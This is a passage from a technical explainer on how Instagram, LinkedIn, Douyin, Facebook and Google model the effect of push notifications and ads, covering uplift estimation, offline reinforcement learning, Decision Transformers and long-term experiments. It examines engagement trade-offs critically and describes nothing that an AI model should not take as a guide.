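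Meta's 2025 description of Facebook notifications doesn't mention RL, and it is not publicly known whether the Horizon policy is still running.

### How Instagram estimated uplift

Instagram sends some users a daily digest, a push notification listing stories (short-lived photos and videos) to watch. It previously used a click-through-rate (CTR) model to drop digests that people were unlikely to click. In a 2022 engineering post, Meta reported that this had raised the click rate considerably but had also directed many digests to people who already used Instagram a lot, many of whom would have watched the stories anyway. Cutting digests to active users was risky because the digests might have been part of the reason some of them were active.

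Meta's engineers therefore estimated the uplift for each user:

uplift = P(active | do(send)) − P(active | do(drop))

The word "do" means that the platform itself sets the action, which is different from looking at people who happened to receive a digest. Suppose Maya opens Instagram almost every day and Tom opens it about once a week, with these invented probabilities:

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
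| Clicks the digest if it arrives | 30% | 8% |
| Active that day if Instagram sends it | 96% | 26% |
| Active that day if Instagram drops it | 95% | 20% |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 1 | 6 |

A click model would send the digest to Maya rather than Tom. Among 1,000 people like her, the digest would get 300 clicks but bring in only 10 people who would otherwise have stayed away. Among 1,000 people like Tom, it would get 80 clicks and bring in 60. Instagram could drop the digest for the first 1,000, send it to 200 more people like Tom, and gain two active users while sending 800 fewer notifications. It would also lose 284 clicks, so a team judged by clicks would think the change had failed.

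Instagram couldn't calculate these differences from its old logs. If the click filter had sent digests only to people like Maya and dropped them for people like Tom, recipients would be active 96% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. The digest would appear to add 76 percentage points, when it really added one for people like Maya and six for people like Tom. The engineers therefore ran an experiment that gave each eligible digest a 50% chance of being dropped. Nobody can observe the same person on the same day both with and without a digest, but randomisation makes the two groups alike on average. A neural network then learned how the difference between the groups varied by type of user.

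The last step was to divide up a fixed budget of notifications. Candidate digests arrive throughout the day and the system must decide on each one immediately, so Instagram can't rank them all by uplift and send the best ones. Instead, the engineers converted each uplift estimate into its position among all estimates, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. To send a share r of digests, the system sends those with a position of at least 1 − r. With r = 0.4, it sends a digest if its uplift is in the top 40%. Like Facebook's PID controller, this keeps volume steady when the model's estimates drift, and it leaves the choice of r to people.

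According to Meta, the new model sent substantially fewer digests than the CTR model with no decline in engagement. Meta gave no figures for either result and did not report whether fewer people disabled notifications. It listed an improved user experience among the benefits, but based this on the drop in digests rather than on a survey or other measure of satisfaction.

In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) tested a related method for recommendations on Spotify's home screen. Their model estimated how likely a user was to play something if Spotify recommended it, and how likely the user was to find and play it without help. Spotify then withheld recommendations for things the user was likely to play anyway. In a two-week test on millions of users, it showed 7.1% fewer recommendations. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%,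 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

Vlontzos and colleagues concluded that about 93% of the original recommendations had led people to content they wouldn't otherwise have found, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Engineers had set the cut-offs to reach a target reduction, so the 7% partly reflects how much they chose to cut. The team also couldn't subtract one probability from the other to get an uplift. That requires measuring the same outcome over the same period for both groups, and Spotify counted plays for up to a few hours after showing a recommendation but for two days after withholding one.

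Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, also uses uplift for push notifications. *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much each combination of timing and style adds to a user's activity, and what that combination costs. Daily active users rose by 0.5% in online experiments.

### Added value today and added value later

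Estimating same-day uplift does not correct a model's short-sightedness. Suppose each digest carries a 1% chance that Tom disables notifications, and that he would then make eight fewer visits over the following year. The expected loss is 0.08 visits, which is more than the 0.06 visits the digest gains today. A model of same-day uplift would still send the digest, because it estimates today's effect correctly but leaves out the rest of the year.

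Predicting long-term outcomes doesn't by itself measure the effect of a notification. If a model predicted whether someone would still be active a month after receiving one, Maya would score very highly because she is a loyal user who would be active without it. At Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues planned ahead but had to guess how much of the link between past and future opens was causal.

In principle, the difference between Q(send) and Q(drop) deals with both. When γ = 0, it is the immediate uplift in reward minus the penalty for sending, and a higher γ adds later effects. For Tom, the difference would be 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02 before any penalty, so the system would drop the digest. But the short horizons that Liu and colleagues tried would miss most of the eight lost visits.

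Engineers could also train an uplift model to predict longer-term effects by measuring activity, or the share of users who still allow notifications, two months after a randomised decision. But the effect of a single digest would then be tiny and hard to separate from the effects of dozens of others. Instagram's experiment also randomised each digest separately, so it estimated the effect of one more digest on people who still receive about half of them. To measure the effect of receiving far fewer notifications for months, a platform has to keep the same people at a lower volume throughout.

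### Instagram's penalty for repetition

A later change at Instagram addressed annoyance more directly, using a rule instead of a longer horizon. In 2025, Meta said that models trained for engagement could keep sending notifications about the same friend or the same part of the app. Someone who had recently watched many stories might get notifications only about stories, even if they also liked reels, Instagram's short videos. Meta warned that this could make notifications feel like spam and lead people to disable them.

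The new system multiplies each notification's original score, R, by a diversity factor, D:

final score = R × D

D = (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one in one respect, such as author or type, and 0 if it isn't. Each w, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a story from a friend scores 0.20, but Instagram has just sent a notification about another of that friend's stories. With a weight of 0.4 for the author and 0.3 for the type, D = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the final score falls to 0.084. A reel from someone else with a score of 0.12 and no penalty would now rank above it. If there were no reel and the minimum score for sending were 0.10, Instagram would send nothing.

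Meta reported that the change significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised CTR, but gave no figures. CTR could have risen even if variety didn't make people more willing to click, because the penalties mostly remove notifications that were only just good enough to send, and removing weak candidates raises the average, as Twitter's threshold did. The total number of clicks and the share of people disabling notifications would be more informative.

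The original scores still come from models trained on clicks and other engagement, such as time spent. Meta's post does not mention uplift, so Maya could still receive a varied set of notifications that she doesn't need. The penalties in the initial version depended only on similarity, so ten sufficiently different notifications in an hour would incur none. Meta planned to strengthen the penalties as a person received more notifications or got them in quick succession.

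## LinkedIn and Douyin learn when to send from logged behaviour

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has tried to use records of its earlier decisions and what users did afterwards to learn how to space out notifications, whereas Instagram's engineers set their penalties for repetition by hand. LinkedIn started with a supervised model and a hand-tuned threshold, and later moved to reinforcement learning. In August 2026, Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for China, described a related system that also chooses when to make its next decision.

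### Which notification caused the visit?

Many LinkedIn notifications only raise the badge count, the small number on the app's icon, and the user has to open the app to see what is new. This suits news that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. But people respond to badges slowly, so several notifications may build up before the user opens the app.

Visits are harder to attribute to notifications than clicks are, because a user clicks on one particular notification. Suppose LinkedIn raises Ana's badge count at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00, and she opens the app at 16:00. If engineers credit the visit to the last notification, they ignore that a count of three may have drawn her in when a count of one had not. If they credit all three, they count one visit three times. She might also have opened the app anyway.

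Yuan, Zhang and colleagues tackled the double counting with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as a heart attack. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), the clock starts at each notification and stops at the next visit or the next notification, whichever comes first. Ana's record then holds two three-hour intervals without a visit and a one-hour interval that ended in one. Statisticians call the first two intervals *censored*, because they show that Ana had not come within three hours but not when she would have come. The model learns from both kinds by maximising

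L = product of f(t) over visits × product of [1 − F(t)] over censored intervals

F(t) is the probability of a visit within time t, and f(t) is the corresponding density. Each visit counts once.

LinkedIn trained the model on a week of badge notifications and visits from hundreds of millions of users. The inputs included the badge count, the time of the last visit, and the number of visits and notifications in the past week. The team measured accuracy by how often the model gave a higher probability to a case that ended in a visit than to one that did not. For visits within 24 hours, the model did so about 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard classifier with the same inputs. The classifier got worse when the team extended the window to 48 hours, probably because it then credited each visit to even more notifications.

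The system then compared two probabilities of a visit in the next four hours:

send if [P(visit | send) − P(visit | hold)] / P(visit | hold) > τ

The numerator is the uplift, and τ is a threshold that engineers choose. In LinkedIn's data, the longer a user had stayed away since the last notification, the less likely they were to visit in the next few hours. The paper models this as F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt^α), with α below 1. The table uses invented values. In it, α is 0.5, and λ is 0.10 if the system holds the notification and 0.11 if it raises the badge count.

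| Hours since last notification | P(visit), hold | P(visit), send | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 19.7% | 1.7 |
| 21 | 4.1% | 19.7% | 3.8 |

With τ = 2, the system waits after five hours and sends after 21, so the rule spaces out notifications without a separate limit. Most of the uplift in this example comes from restarting the clock, since P(visit) after sending would still be 18.1% if λ stayed at 0.10. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a new badge renews a user's attention. Instagram randomised its digests to measure their effect, but LinkedIn learned from ordinary logs. If LinkedIn had tended to send notifications when people were about to use the app anyway, the model could have attributed those visits to the badge. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues argued that a controlled experiment would leave people without timely notifications, take too long for inactive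 users, and cost too much to repeat each time LinkedIn retrained the model.

In a one-week A/B test, the model produced 1.86% more sessions (separate periods of use) than sending each notification as soon as it was ready, and 0.67% more than a simple rule that sent notifications only when the badge count was 0 or 1. The simple rule therefore achieved about two-thirds of the model's gain over immediate sending.

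### Replacing the threshold with a longer horizon

With τ = 0, the LinkedIn system would send whenever the immediate uplift was positive. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that a myopic system at Twitter would always send. A higher τ makes the system hold notifications back in case a better moment comes, but engineers couldn't work out from the model how high to set it. They had to find the value with A/B tests, which usually took one to three weeks after each change to the model.

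Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, replaced the threshold with a deep Q-network, the type Facebook had used. LinkedIn keeps less urgent notifications in a queue for each user. Every few hours, the system takes the top one and either sends it or puts it back. A separate rule sends or drops notifications that are about to expire. The state includes the badge count, the queue length, the number of notifications sent in the past 24 hours, the time of the last visit and the number of visits in the past week. The reward is a visit before the next decision.

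There is no penalty for sending, but waiting can still be better because a notification held now can usually be sent later. If sending one this evening would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a visit and sending it tomorrow morning would add 3, a system with γ = 0 sends it this evening and one with γ close to 1 waits. Sending too early can also weaken the next notification. In the earlier survival model, an extra badge made less difference when the count was already high.

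RL also doesn't require identifying which of Ana's three badges brought her back, because the Bellman equation passes part of the visit's value back to earlier states. Over many users, the network learns whether states with three unseen notifications tend to lead to more visits than states with one.

The training data must still include both sending and holding in similar states. LinkedIn therefore added random decisions to its existing policy for a small share of users for one week, and trained the network on the resulting log. In a one-week A/B test against a survival model with the same input features, the network produced 0.30% more sessions with 3.49% fewer notifications, and click-through rate rose by 4.53%.

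Users also "unfollowed" notifications 4.37% less often. Since they received 3.49% fewer notifications, the rate per notification fell by only about 0.9%, and Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the lower volume. They noted that the reward could include a penalty when a user disables notifications, but did not use one. They also acknowledged that a one-week test could not show whether the system improved engagement over, say, a year, which would be expensive to measure.

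### Why learning from a log is unstable

Facebook's daily retraining limited extrapolation error, but a network that learns only from a fixed log has no such correction. Suppose LinkedIn's old policy almost never sent notifications at 2 a.m. Sending at that hour has a true value of 3 and holding has a value of 5, but the network estimates 6 for sending. The error spreads to earlier states through the Bellman equation, and the log has too few 2 a.m. sends to correct it.

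Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues used a Double Deep Q-Network (Double DQN), which reduces overestimation of action values by having the current network pick the next action and an older copy estimate its value. An overestimate then has less effect unless both networks make it.

Training was still unreliable. In a simulation of LinkedIn's notification queue, the team trained 128 policies on the same data, changing only settings such as the learning rate and network size. Only 38 earned more reward than the policy that had produced the data. Deploying a trained network without a further check would therefore have been more likely to harm the service than to improve it.

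Checking a new policy from the log is also difficult. The standard method gives more weight to logged histories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. A decision every four hours adds up to 42 a week. If the old policy had chosen between sending and holding at random, a week in which all its choices matched the new policy's would get a weight of 2⁴², or more than 4 trillion, and every other week would get 0. The team reduced this problem by estimating how often each kind of state would occur under the new policy and weighting the logged decisions accordingly.

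*Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) deals with overestimates during training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a way to learn values that stay below a policy's true value, so that the system doesn't choose an action merely because the log says little about it. For LinkedIn's two actions, CQL adds this penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = log(e^Q(send) + e^Q(hold)) − Q(logged action)

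In the 2 a.m. example, Q(send) = 6 and Q(hold) = 5, and the logged action is hold. The first term is 6.31, so the penalty is 1.31. Training can reduce it by lowering the value of sending and raising the value of holding. If the old policy had often sent notifications in similar states, those examples would have the opposite effect, and the estimates would depend more on the rewards that followed. A second setting controls the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the new policy will do little more than copy the old one.

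Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on LinkedIn's near-real-time notifications, such as an alert about a live video. The system sends or drops most of these immediately, although it can return less urgent ones to the queue. The state resembles the earlier one, and the reward combines three objectives:

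r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × P(click) − w₃ × notifications sent

Engineers choose the weights. P(click) comes from an existing supervised model, so a system that plans ahead still uses predictions of the immediate response. LinkedIn again trained on a week of partly random notification decisions for a small share of users. It compared two RL policies with a supervised system that combined predicted visits and clicks and applied a tuned threshold.

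| Change from supervised system | Double DQN | Double DQN with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| CTR | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Without CQL, LinkedIn's system sent many more notifications and the site lost weekly users, even though the reward counted visits and penalised volume. A long-horizon objective doesn't guarantee a good long-term result, because the system also has to estimate values accurately. LinkedIn deployed the CQL version to all users.

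Visits are also noisy, since people often come without a notification and stay away after receiving one. In another test, Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the visits in the reward with a supervised model's predictions of them. Sessions rose by a further 0.35% and notifications fell by 1.44%, but weekly active users, a longer-term measure, did not change. Across six policies, estimates from logs tracked live results more closely for notification volume (r² = 0.94) than for weekly active users (r² = 0.68).

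### Asking for a good outcome

LinkedIn still found CQL hard to work with. Policies trained on the same data could behave very differently, and training often became unstable when engineers added more information about users and notifications. In 2025, the company reported that it had moved to a *Decision Transformer*, which doesn't use the Bellman equation.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, predicts the next item in a sequence. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained one on sequences of states, actions and *returns-to-go*. The return-to-go is the total reward from a given point to the end of the sequence, which engineers can calculate for every logged decision because they already know what happened next. The model learns to predict the logged action from the state and the return that followed. Engineers then enter a high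 return, and the model produces the actions that tended to come before such a return.

Suppose a log contains 500 sends and 500 holds in similar states. The user made at least four visits in the following week after 100 of the sends and 150 of the holds. A model that copied the log would choose each action half the time. If engineers set a target of at least four visits, the model instead matches the split among those 250 cases, 60% of which were holds, so it favours holding.

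This is supervised learning with a long horizon. The model learns to predict the logged action, with the later visits as one of its inputs. No estimate depends on another, which removes the main source of instability in the Q-networks. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a model trained only on random walks through a small network of points could produce the shortest route when asked for the highest return.

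In LinkedIn's version, described in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) by Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, the system can raise the badge count, send a push, or send nothing. The state includes recent notifications, past visits, the user's profile and the content of the candidate notification. There are several rewards, covering predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for volume, and the model keeps them separate. For each one, the return-to-go is

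R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^H r_H

H is the number of future decisions the calculation covers. The training data came from one week in which LinkedIn added random choices to the CQL policy for 2% of users, so the horizon could not have been longer than a week. The method can account for distant outcomes only if the log is long enough to include them.

The original Decision Transformer starts with a target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. LinkedIn couldn't do this, because a click may come after the next decision, and a user's notifications have no natural end. Ocejo and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the range of returns likely in the current state, and set the target at roughly the 70th percentile. The target might be two visits for an occasional user and eight for a frequent one. A much higher target could take the model outside anything in its data. In separate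 tests, raising the target return for the click reward increased the actual click-through rate.

The model predicted the logged action correctly 96.7% of the time. That measures how well it could reproduce past decisions, most of which came from the CQL policy, but not whether its own decisions were better. The evidence on whether they were comes from one-week A/B tests, each covering 2% of users. The first row of the table compares the full system with CQL, and the other rows show the effect of adding each part.

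| | Sessions | Notifications | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system compared with CQL | +0.72% | −1.68% | not significant |
| Basic Decision Transformer | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
| Learned return targets | not significant | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | not significant |

The basic version used no history beyond the current state, yet it accounted for most of the increase in sessions. It also had much more information than the CQL policy. The number of input features grew more than tenfold across LinkedIn's later models. The test therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the new learning method from the benefit of better inputs. Ocejo and colleagues gave a larger CQL network the same information but could not get a stable or effective policy, so the new method's main advantage for LinkedIn may have been its ability to use more information.

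A Decision Transformer can also learn to repeat decisions that succeeded only by luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) gave one a choice between a safe action that always earned 1 and gambles that could earn the same amount but lost money on average. Some gambles in the log had earned 1, so when given a target return of 1, the model still gambled some of the time and averaged −0.02. More data would not have fixed this, but CQL learned to take the safe action and scored 1.

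Notifications could cause the same problem. Suppose holding a notification back always leads to three visits in the next week, while sending it leads to four visits 60% of the time and none the other 40%, when it annoys the user. Sending averages only 2.4 visits, but a model given a target of four will send. Engineers who selected weeks that went well would also exclude the weeks in which users disabled notifications. LinkedIn's use of predicted clicks and moderate targets should reduce the role of luck, but its visit reward is still based on the visits that occurred. The company reported no results on how often users disabled notifications.

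### A system that chooses when to decide again

The LinkedIn systems make decisions at set intervals or when notifications arrive. Frequent checks use a lot of computing power, while infrequent ones can miss a good moment. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, a Douyin system that sets the time of its next check.

STEPS uses two models: an execution agent that decides whether to send a push, and a planning agent that sets the wait before the next check. If the planning agent sets a three-hour wait at 10:00, STEPS checks the user again at 13:00 with up-to-date information about their activity. An event such as a favourite creator starting a live video can trigger an earlier check. A small filtering model discards unpromising checks before the system compares possible videos, because a full check uses more than 50 times as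 much computing power as the filter. Fixed rules also prevent a push for some minutes after the last one or after the user has been active.

Both main models build on the Decision Transformer. The state includes the user's features, the current time and the time of the last push notification. The actions are to send a notification or hold it and to set the next waiting time. Douyin trained and tested the models offline on more than six months of logs from over a billion users.

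Zhang and colleagues found that a standard Decision Transformer chose about the same waiting time whether they requested a return of 0 or 1. The return was a single noisy number beside a large amount of information about the user, so the model could predict past behaviour almost as well without it, and would then simply copy the old system. The team changed the network so that it multiplied the user information by the requested return. The model then waited about 1.8 times as long when they requested 0 as when they requested 1.

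Douyin also went back to using the Bellman equation for the decision to send. Suppose the old system correctly held back a notification at noon, then sent five in the evening and led the user to disable notifications. The observed return would make the noon decision look bad. The Bellman equation values each decision as if the best available action comes next, so the later mistakes don't lower the value of the noon decision. STEPS uses these values to give more weight to better actions while it learns from the log.

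In a live test, a version trained on observed returns did well at first, but its advantage faded almost to zero, while the Bellman version's advantage rose and then held steady. Zhang and colleagues did not use the same method for the planner because they found it harder to tune and prone to *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers intended. The planner's effect on users was especially noisy because other parts of the system could still block a push.

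The full 14-day test compared STEPS with Douyin's existing system, which used uplift estimates to plan each user's notifications a day ahead. The test also included a Decision Transformer that made decisions at fixed intervals.

| Change from existing system | User active days | Users revoking permission | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | −0.0670% | +0.0205% | +6.548% |
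| STEPS | +0.2843% | −1.9089% | −79.42% |

STEPS increased active days while reducing revoked permissions. The reduction is relative, so if 10,000 users would have revoked permission under the old system, about 9,809 would do so under STEPS. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many users revoked permission.

Most of the benefit came from planning, which accounted for 0.1808 percentage points of the increase in active days and about half of the decline in revocations. With the planner, the share of pushes that arrived within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 35.93%, and the median gap between pushes grew by 25.6%.

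The team also reported how using Bellman values changed the number of pushes that users received each day. The share of users who received more than 30 fell by 9.30%, and the share who received 21 to 30 fell by 6.87%. The share who received none fell by 4.06%, while the share who received 1 to 20 rose by 20.31%. The system therefore reduced the heaviest volumes but also sent pushes to some people who would otherwise have received none. Because the four groups cover everyone, the percentages imply that only 17 to 31% of users received 1 to 20 pushes a day before the change, and the rest received either none or more than 20.

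### Disabling as a term in the reward

STEPS tries to maximise a return that sets the benefits of notifications against their harms:

R = sum of (r⁺ − λr⁻)

The positive reward, r⁺, is 1 when the user becomes active for the first time that day. Further pushes that day add no positive reward. The negative reward, r⁻, represents harm, mainly the user revoking permission for notifications. λ determines how much the harm counts. Training covers values of λ between 0 and 1, which lets Douyin change the balance later without retraining.

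Suppose a push raises the chance of an active day by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a revocation by 0.2 points. If a revocation counts as 1, the net value with λ = 1 is 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003, so STEPS would send the push. If the push instead raised the chance of a revocation by 0.6 points, the net value would be −0.001 and STEPS would not send it. With λ = 0.5, STEPS would send the push in both cases.

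This includes disabling in the reward, but may still give it too little weight. If r⁻ is 1 for each revocation, as the definitions suggest, then even λ = 1 makes a revocation only as bad as losing one active day. In the first section's invented example, a user who disables notifications visits on 30% of days instead of 40%, or about 36 fewer visits a year. STEPS has a horizon of about one day, so its reward does not count those later losses separately. Including them would require a much larger λ or a longer horizon.

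Disabling also counted when Twitter chose its daily caps, which it compared using

utility = expected logins + α × P(user is still reachable)

over two months. With α = 0, the system chose the cap with the most predicted logins, and a higher α protected more users from being driven to opt out. Twitter included reachability because even two months of logins would not reveal the full loss from an opt-out. Both companies had to decide how many visits one user's permission was worth.

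A short horizon can also reward the wrong messages. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test of about five push messages on a large consumer marketplace. The messages with the strongest same-day response tended to have the lowest conversion (the share of people who took the action the marketplace ultimately wanted), with a correlation of about −0.8, even though people who responded on the same day were more likely to convert. Measuring the response over a longer period reversed the result. Five messages are too few to establish a general pattern, but the test shows how a measure can predict which users will convert and still favour the wrong messages.

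### The regular user who has not come by evening

Zhang and colleagues also examined how often STEPS approved pushes to people who had not yet opened Douyin that day. For frequent users, approvals rose relative to the comparison system as the day went on and peaked in the evening. For people who rarely used the app, STEPS approved pushes less often than the comparison system did. The team concluded that notifying a regular user who is still absent at night is valuable, while an occasional user is unlikely to open the app whatever the system does.

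The reward makes this pattern easy to understand. The table gives invented chances that a person will open the app before midnight.

| | Without a push | With a push | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular user at 9:00 | 95% | 96% | 1 |
| Regular user still absent at 21:00 | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| Occasional user still absent at 21:00 | 1% | 2% | 1 |

In the morning, a push adds little because a regular user will probably open the app anyway. If they haven't opened it by evening, a visit is much less certain, so a push can make more difference. Once they open the app, the system receives its full reward for the day, and further pushes that day can't increase it.

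Zhang and colleagues did not test what this implies about the objective, so the following is an inference. A regular user may have stayed away because they were busy and would welcome a reminder, or because they had chosen to take a night off. STEPS receives the same reward for bringing them back in either case. The more regular the user's habit, the larger the reward for interrupting a break from it, unless the push is likely to make them revoke permission. An increase in active days therefore can't show whether STEPS helped people find something they wanted or made it harder for them to stay away.

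## Facebook's year-long experiment with fewer notifications

LinkedIn tested most of its notification systems for about a week, and Douyin tested STEPS for two weeks. Facebook ran one notification experiment for a year. People who received fewer notifications used Facebook less at first, but by the end of the year they were using it more than people who received the usual number.

### What Facebook changed

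Five members of Meta's analytics team described the experiment in a late 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*. A blogger's commentary, *Analytics at Meta* (2023), quotes their main findings. Facebook sent one group of users only a few notifications and tried to pick the most relevant ones. In the team's survey, people could rate a notification up to 5 out of 5. The team recommended sending, for example, only those predicted to get a 5.

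This is still supervised prediction, but the model learns from people's opinions of a notification instead of their clicks. Many people may click on a vague message out of curiosity and still rate it poorly. The high cut-off makes sense because a cut-off of 4 might have removed very little. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms struggle to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Predictions of survey answers can also be rough, and one platform told Cunningham's team that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

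When usage fell, Meta's analysts suspected that they could have both satisfied and active users, so they kept the experiment going. Usage recovered "little by little" and eventually passed that of the comparison group. The analysts concluded that people had needed a long time to change their behaviour, and that less disruption had led to more "organic" usage, meaning visits that no notification had prompted.

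It isn't clear whether the measure that rose was visits or time spent. The analysts' chart caption refers to visits, but *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as a change in time spent. The two can differ because people could visit less often but stay longer. The quoted passages also omit the number of users, the share of notifications that Facebook cut, the number of people who disabled notifications, and the sizes of the initial fall and the later gain, so the final gain could have been 0.1% or 5%.

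The experiment also reduced the number of notifications and improved their quality at the same time. A third group receiving the same low number of randomly chosen notifications would have shown how much the selection mattered.

### Why a two-week test would have kept the notifications

Platforms rarely test a feature for a year before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues say these tests typically run for one or two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, put the usual range at three days to three months.

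Cutting notifications removes the visits they prompt on the very first day, while any benefit takes time to build up. Suppose the cut immediately costs 1% of visits and also produces a gain that slowly grows to 1.5%. If half of that gain arrives within h days, then

effect on day t = −1% + 1.5% × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Participants in Sigerson's workshop said that when a social media platform changes its feed ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. The table uses that estimate and a longer one, because Facebook's recovery seems to have been gradual.

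| | h = 30 days | h = 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on day 14 | −0.59% | −0.85% |
| Effect on day 33 | −0.20% | −0.66% |
| Effect on day 365 | +0.50% | +0.41% |
| Effect turns positive | day 48 | day 143 |
| Lost visits made up in full | day 122 | day 366 |

A team that looked at the results on day 14 would restore the notifications in both cases. Adding more users to the test would only make the team more certain of the loss. The team would also choose the wrong policy after a 33-day test, the length Twitter used. In the slower case, the company would need a full year to win back the visits it had lost, even though the daily effect would have turned positive more than seven months earlier.

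An RL system with too short a horizon would have the same problem. With these numbers and daily decisions, cutting notifications gives a higher discounted return only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.989 when h = 30, or 0.996 when h = 90. When Facebook's engineers used RL to set the frequency of promotional notifications, they tried values of γ between 0.25 and 0.9, and a system with any of those values would learn to keep sending notifications.

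Besides using a higher γ, the system would need to include in its state something that changes as the gain builds up, such as how often the person opens the app unprompted. Otherwise, a user who has regained the habit of visiting could have the same state as one who hasn't, and the system couldn't learn what produced the difference.

### What could have brought usage back

Meta's analysts attributed the eventual increase in usage to unprompted visits. Someone who gets ten notifications a day has little reason to check Facebook, because they will get a notification when something happens. With only one or two a day, they may start opening the app to see what they have missed. Some of this is substitution, as when a person who would have tapped a notification at noon opens the app at one o'clock instead. Substitution can reduce the initial drop in usage, but it can't raise usage above that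 of the comparison group.

People may also have started paying attention to notifications again after months in which nearly every one was worth reading, reversing the habituation that O'Brien and colleagues modelled at Twitter. A higher open rate alone wouldn't prove this, because a stricter filter also raises it.

A difference in how many people disabled notifications could have produced the whole pattern without either change. Suppose 1% of users in the comparison group disable notifications each month, against 0.5% of those who receive fewer. After a year, 11.4% of the comparison group and 5.8% of the other group have disabled them. If people who disable notifications visit a quarter less often, as in the first section's example, this difference amounts to about 1.4% of visits. It would have offset an initial 1% loss in visits by the ninth month.

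The disabling explanation works best if Facebook cut push notifications. The blogger's description of the chart mentions "on-site" notifications, which appear inside Facebook and which people can still receive after they switch off pushes. If the experiment covered only on-site notifications, habits and attention become more likely explanations. An RL system would need a large penalty for disabling in its reward if the disabling explanation is right, or a measure of habit or attention in its state if one of the others is.

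### How Google measured learned blindness

Google had already found a way to isolate a slow change in how people respond to search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how to measure ad blindness and its opposite, *ads sightedness*, in which people become more inclined to click on ads. A long A/B test can't isolate these changes on its own. If policy B shows more ads than policy A, people will click on a smaller share of them from the first day, because the extra ads are weaker. That immediate effect also varies with the seasons and with other changes to the search engine, and the variation can be larger than the slow change the researchers want to measure.

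The Google team followed the test with a *post-period*, in which both groups got the same treatment. Any remaining difference must come from what people experienced earlier. The team also ran a pre-period with identical treatment to check that the groups were alike at the start.

With a post-period, researchers must wait until the treatment ends, which can take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a group that changed every day. Google identified users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day, the team randomly drew new cookies from a large pool that normally received policy A and gave them policy B for that day only. These users saw the same kind of results page as the long-term B group, but they had formed their habits under policy A. The team could measure the learned effect as it developed by comparing the two groups on the same day.

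Some invented click rates show the difference this makes:

| Group | Usual policy | Policy today | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 5.0% |
| New each day | A | B | 4.0% |
| Long-term | B | B | 3.8% |

A simple comparison of A with B shows a fall of 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%. Most of this fall, from 5.0% to 4.0%, happens as soon as people with ordinary habits see policy B. The remaining fall, from 4.0% to 3.8%, is learned and amounts to 5%.

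Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the amount and ranking of ads in this way. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level in each case, and the same learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well:

learned effect on day t = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

This is the same kind of curve as in the Facebook example above, with k = 0.693/h. The team then built models to predict the final effect from early measurements. They had very little data, because each data point was a separate study that usually took about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, including how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

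Google acted on the results by changing its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues reported was good for both users and the business. A page can show fewer ads without losing clicks overall. Suppose it has one ad that 5% of people click and another that 1% click. Removing the weaker ad loses one click in six, but if people then pay more attention and click the remaining ad 20% more often, total clicks return to their original level.

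Facebook could have used the same method by sending both groups the same notifications for a few weeks at the end of the year. A higher open rate in the group used to fewer notifications would then have been evidence of recovered attention, and more unprompted visits would have been evidence of a new habit. The number of people who still allowed notifications would have shown the effect of disabling them. These weeks would also have helped show how much of the fall in Twitter's open rate happened because people stopped paying attention, which Twitter's test left open.

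### How often results reverse

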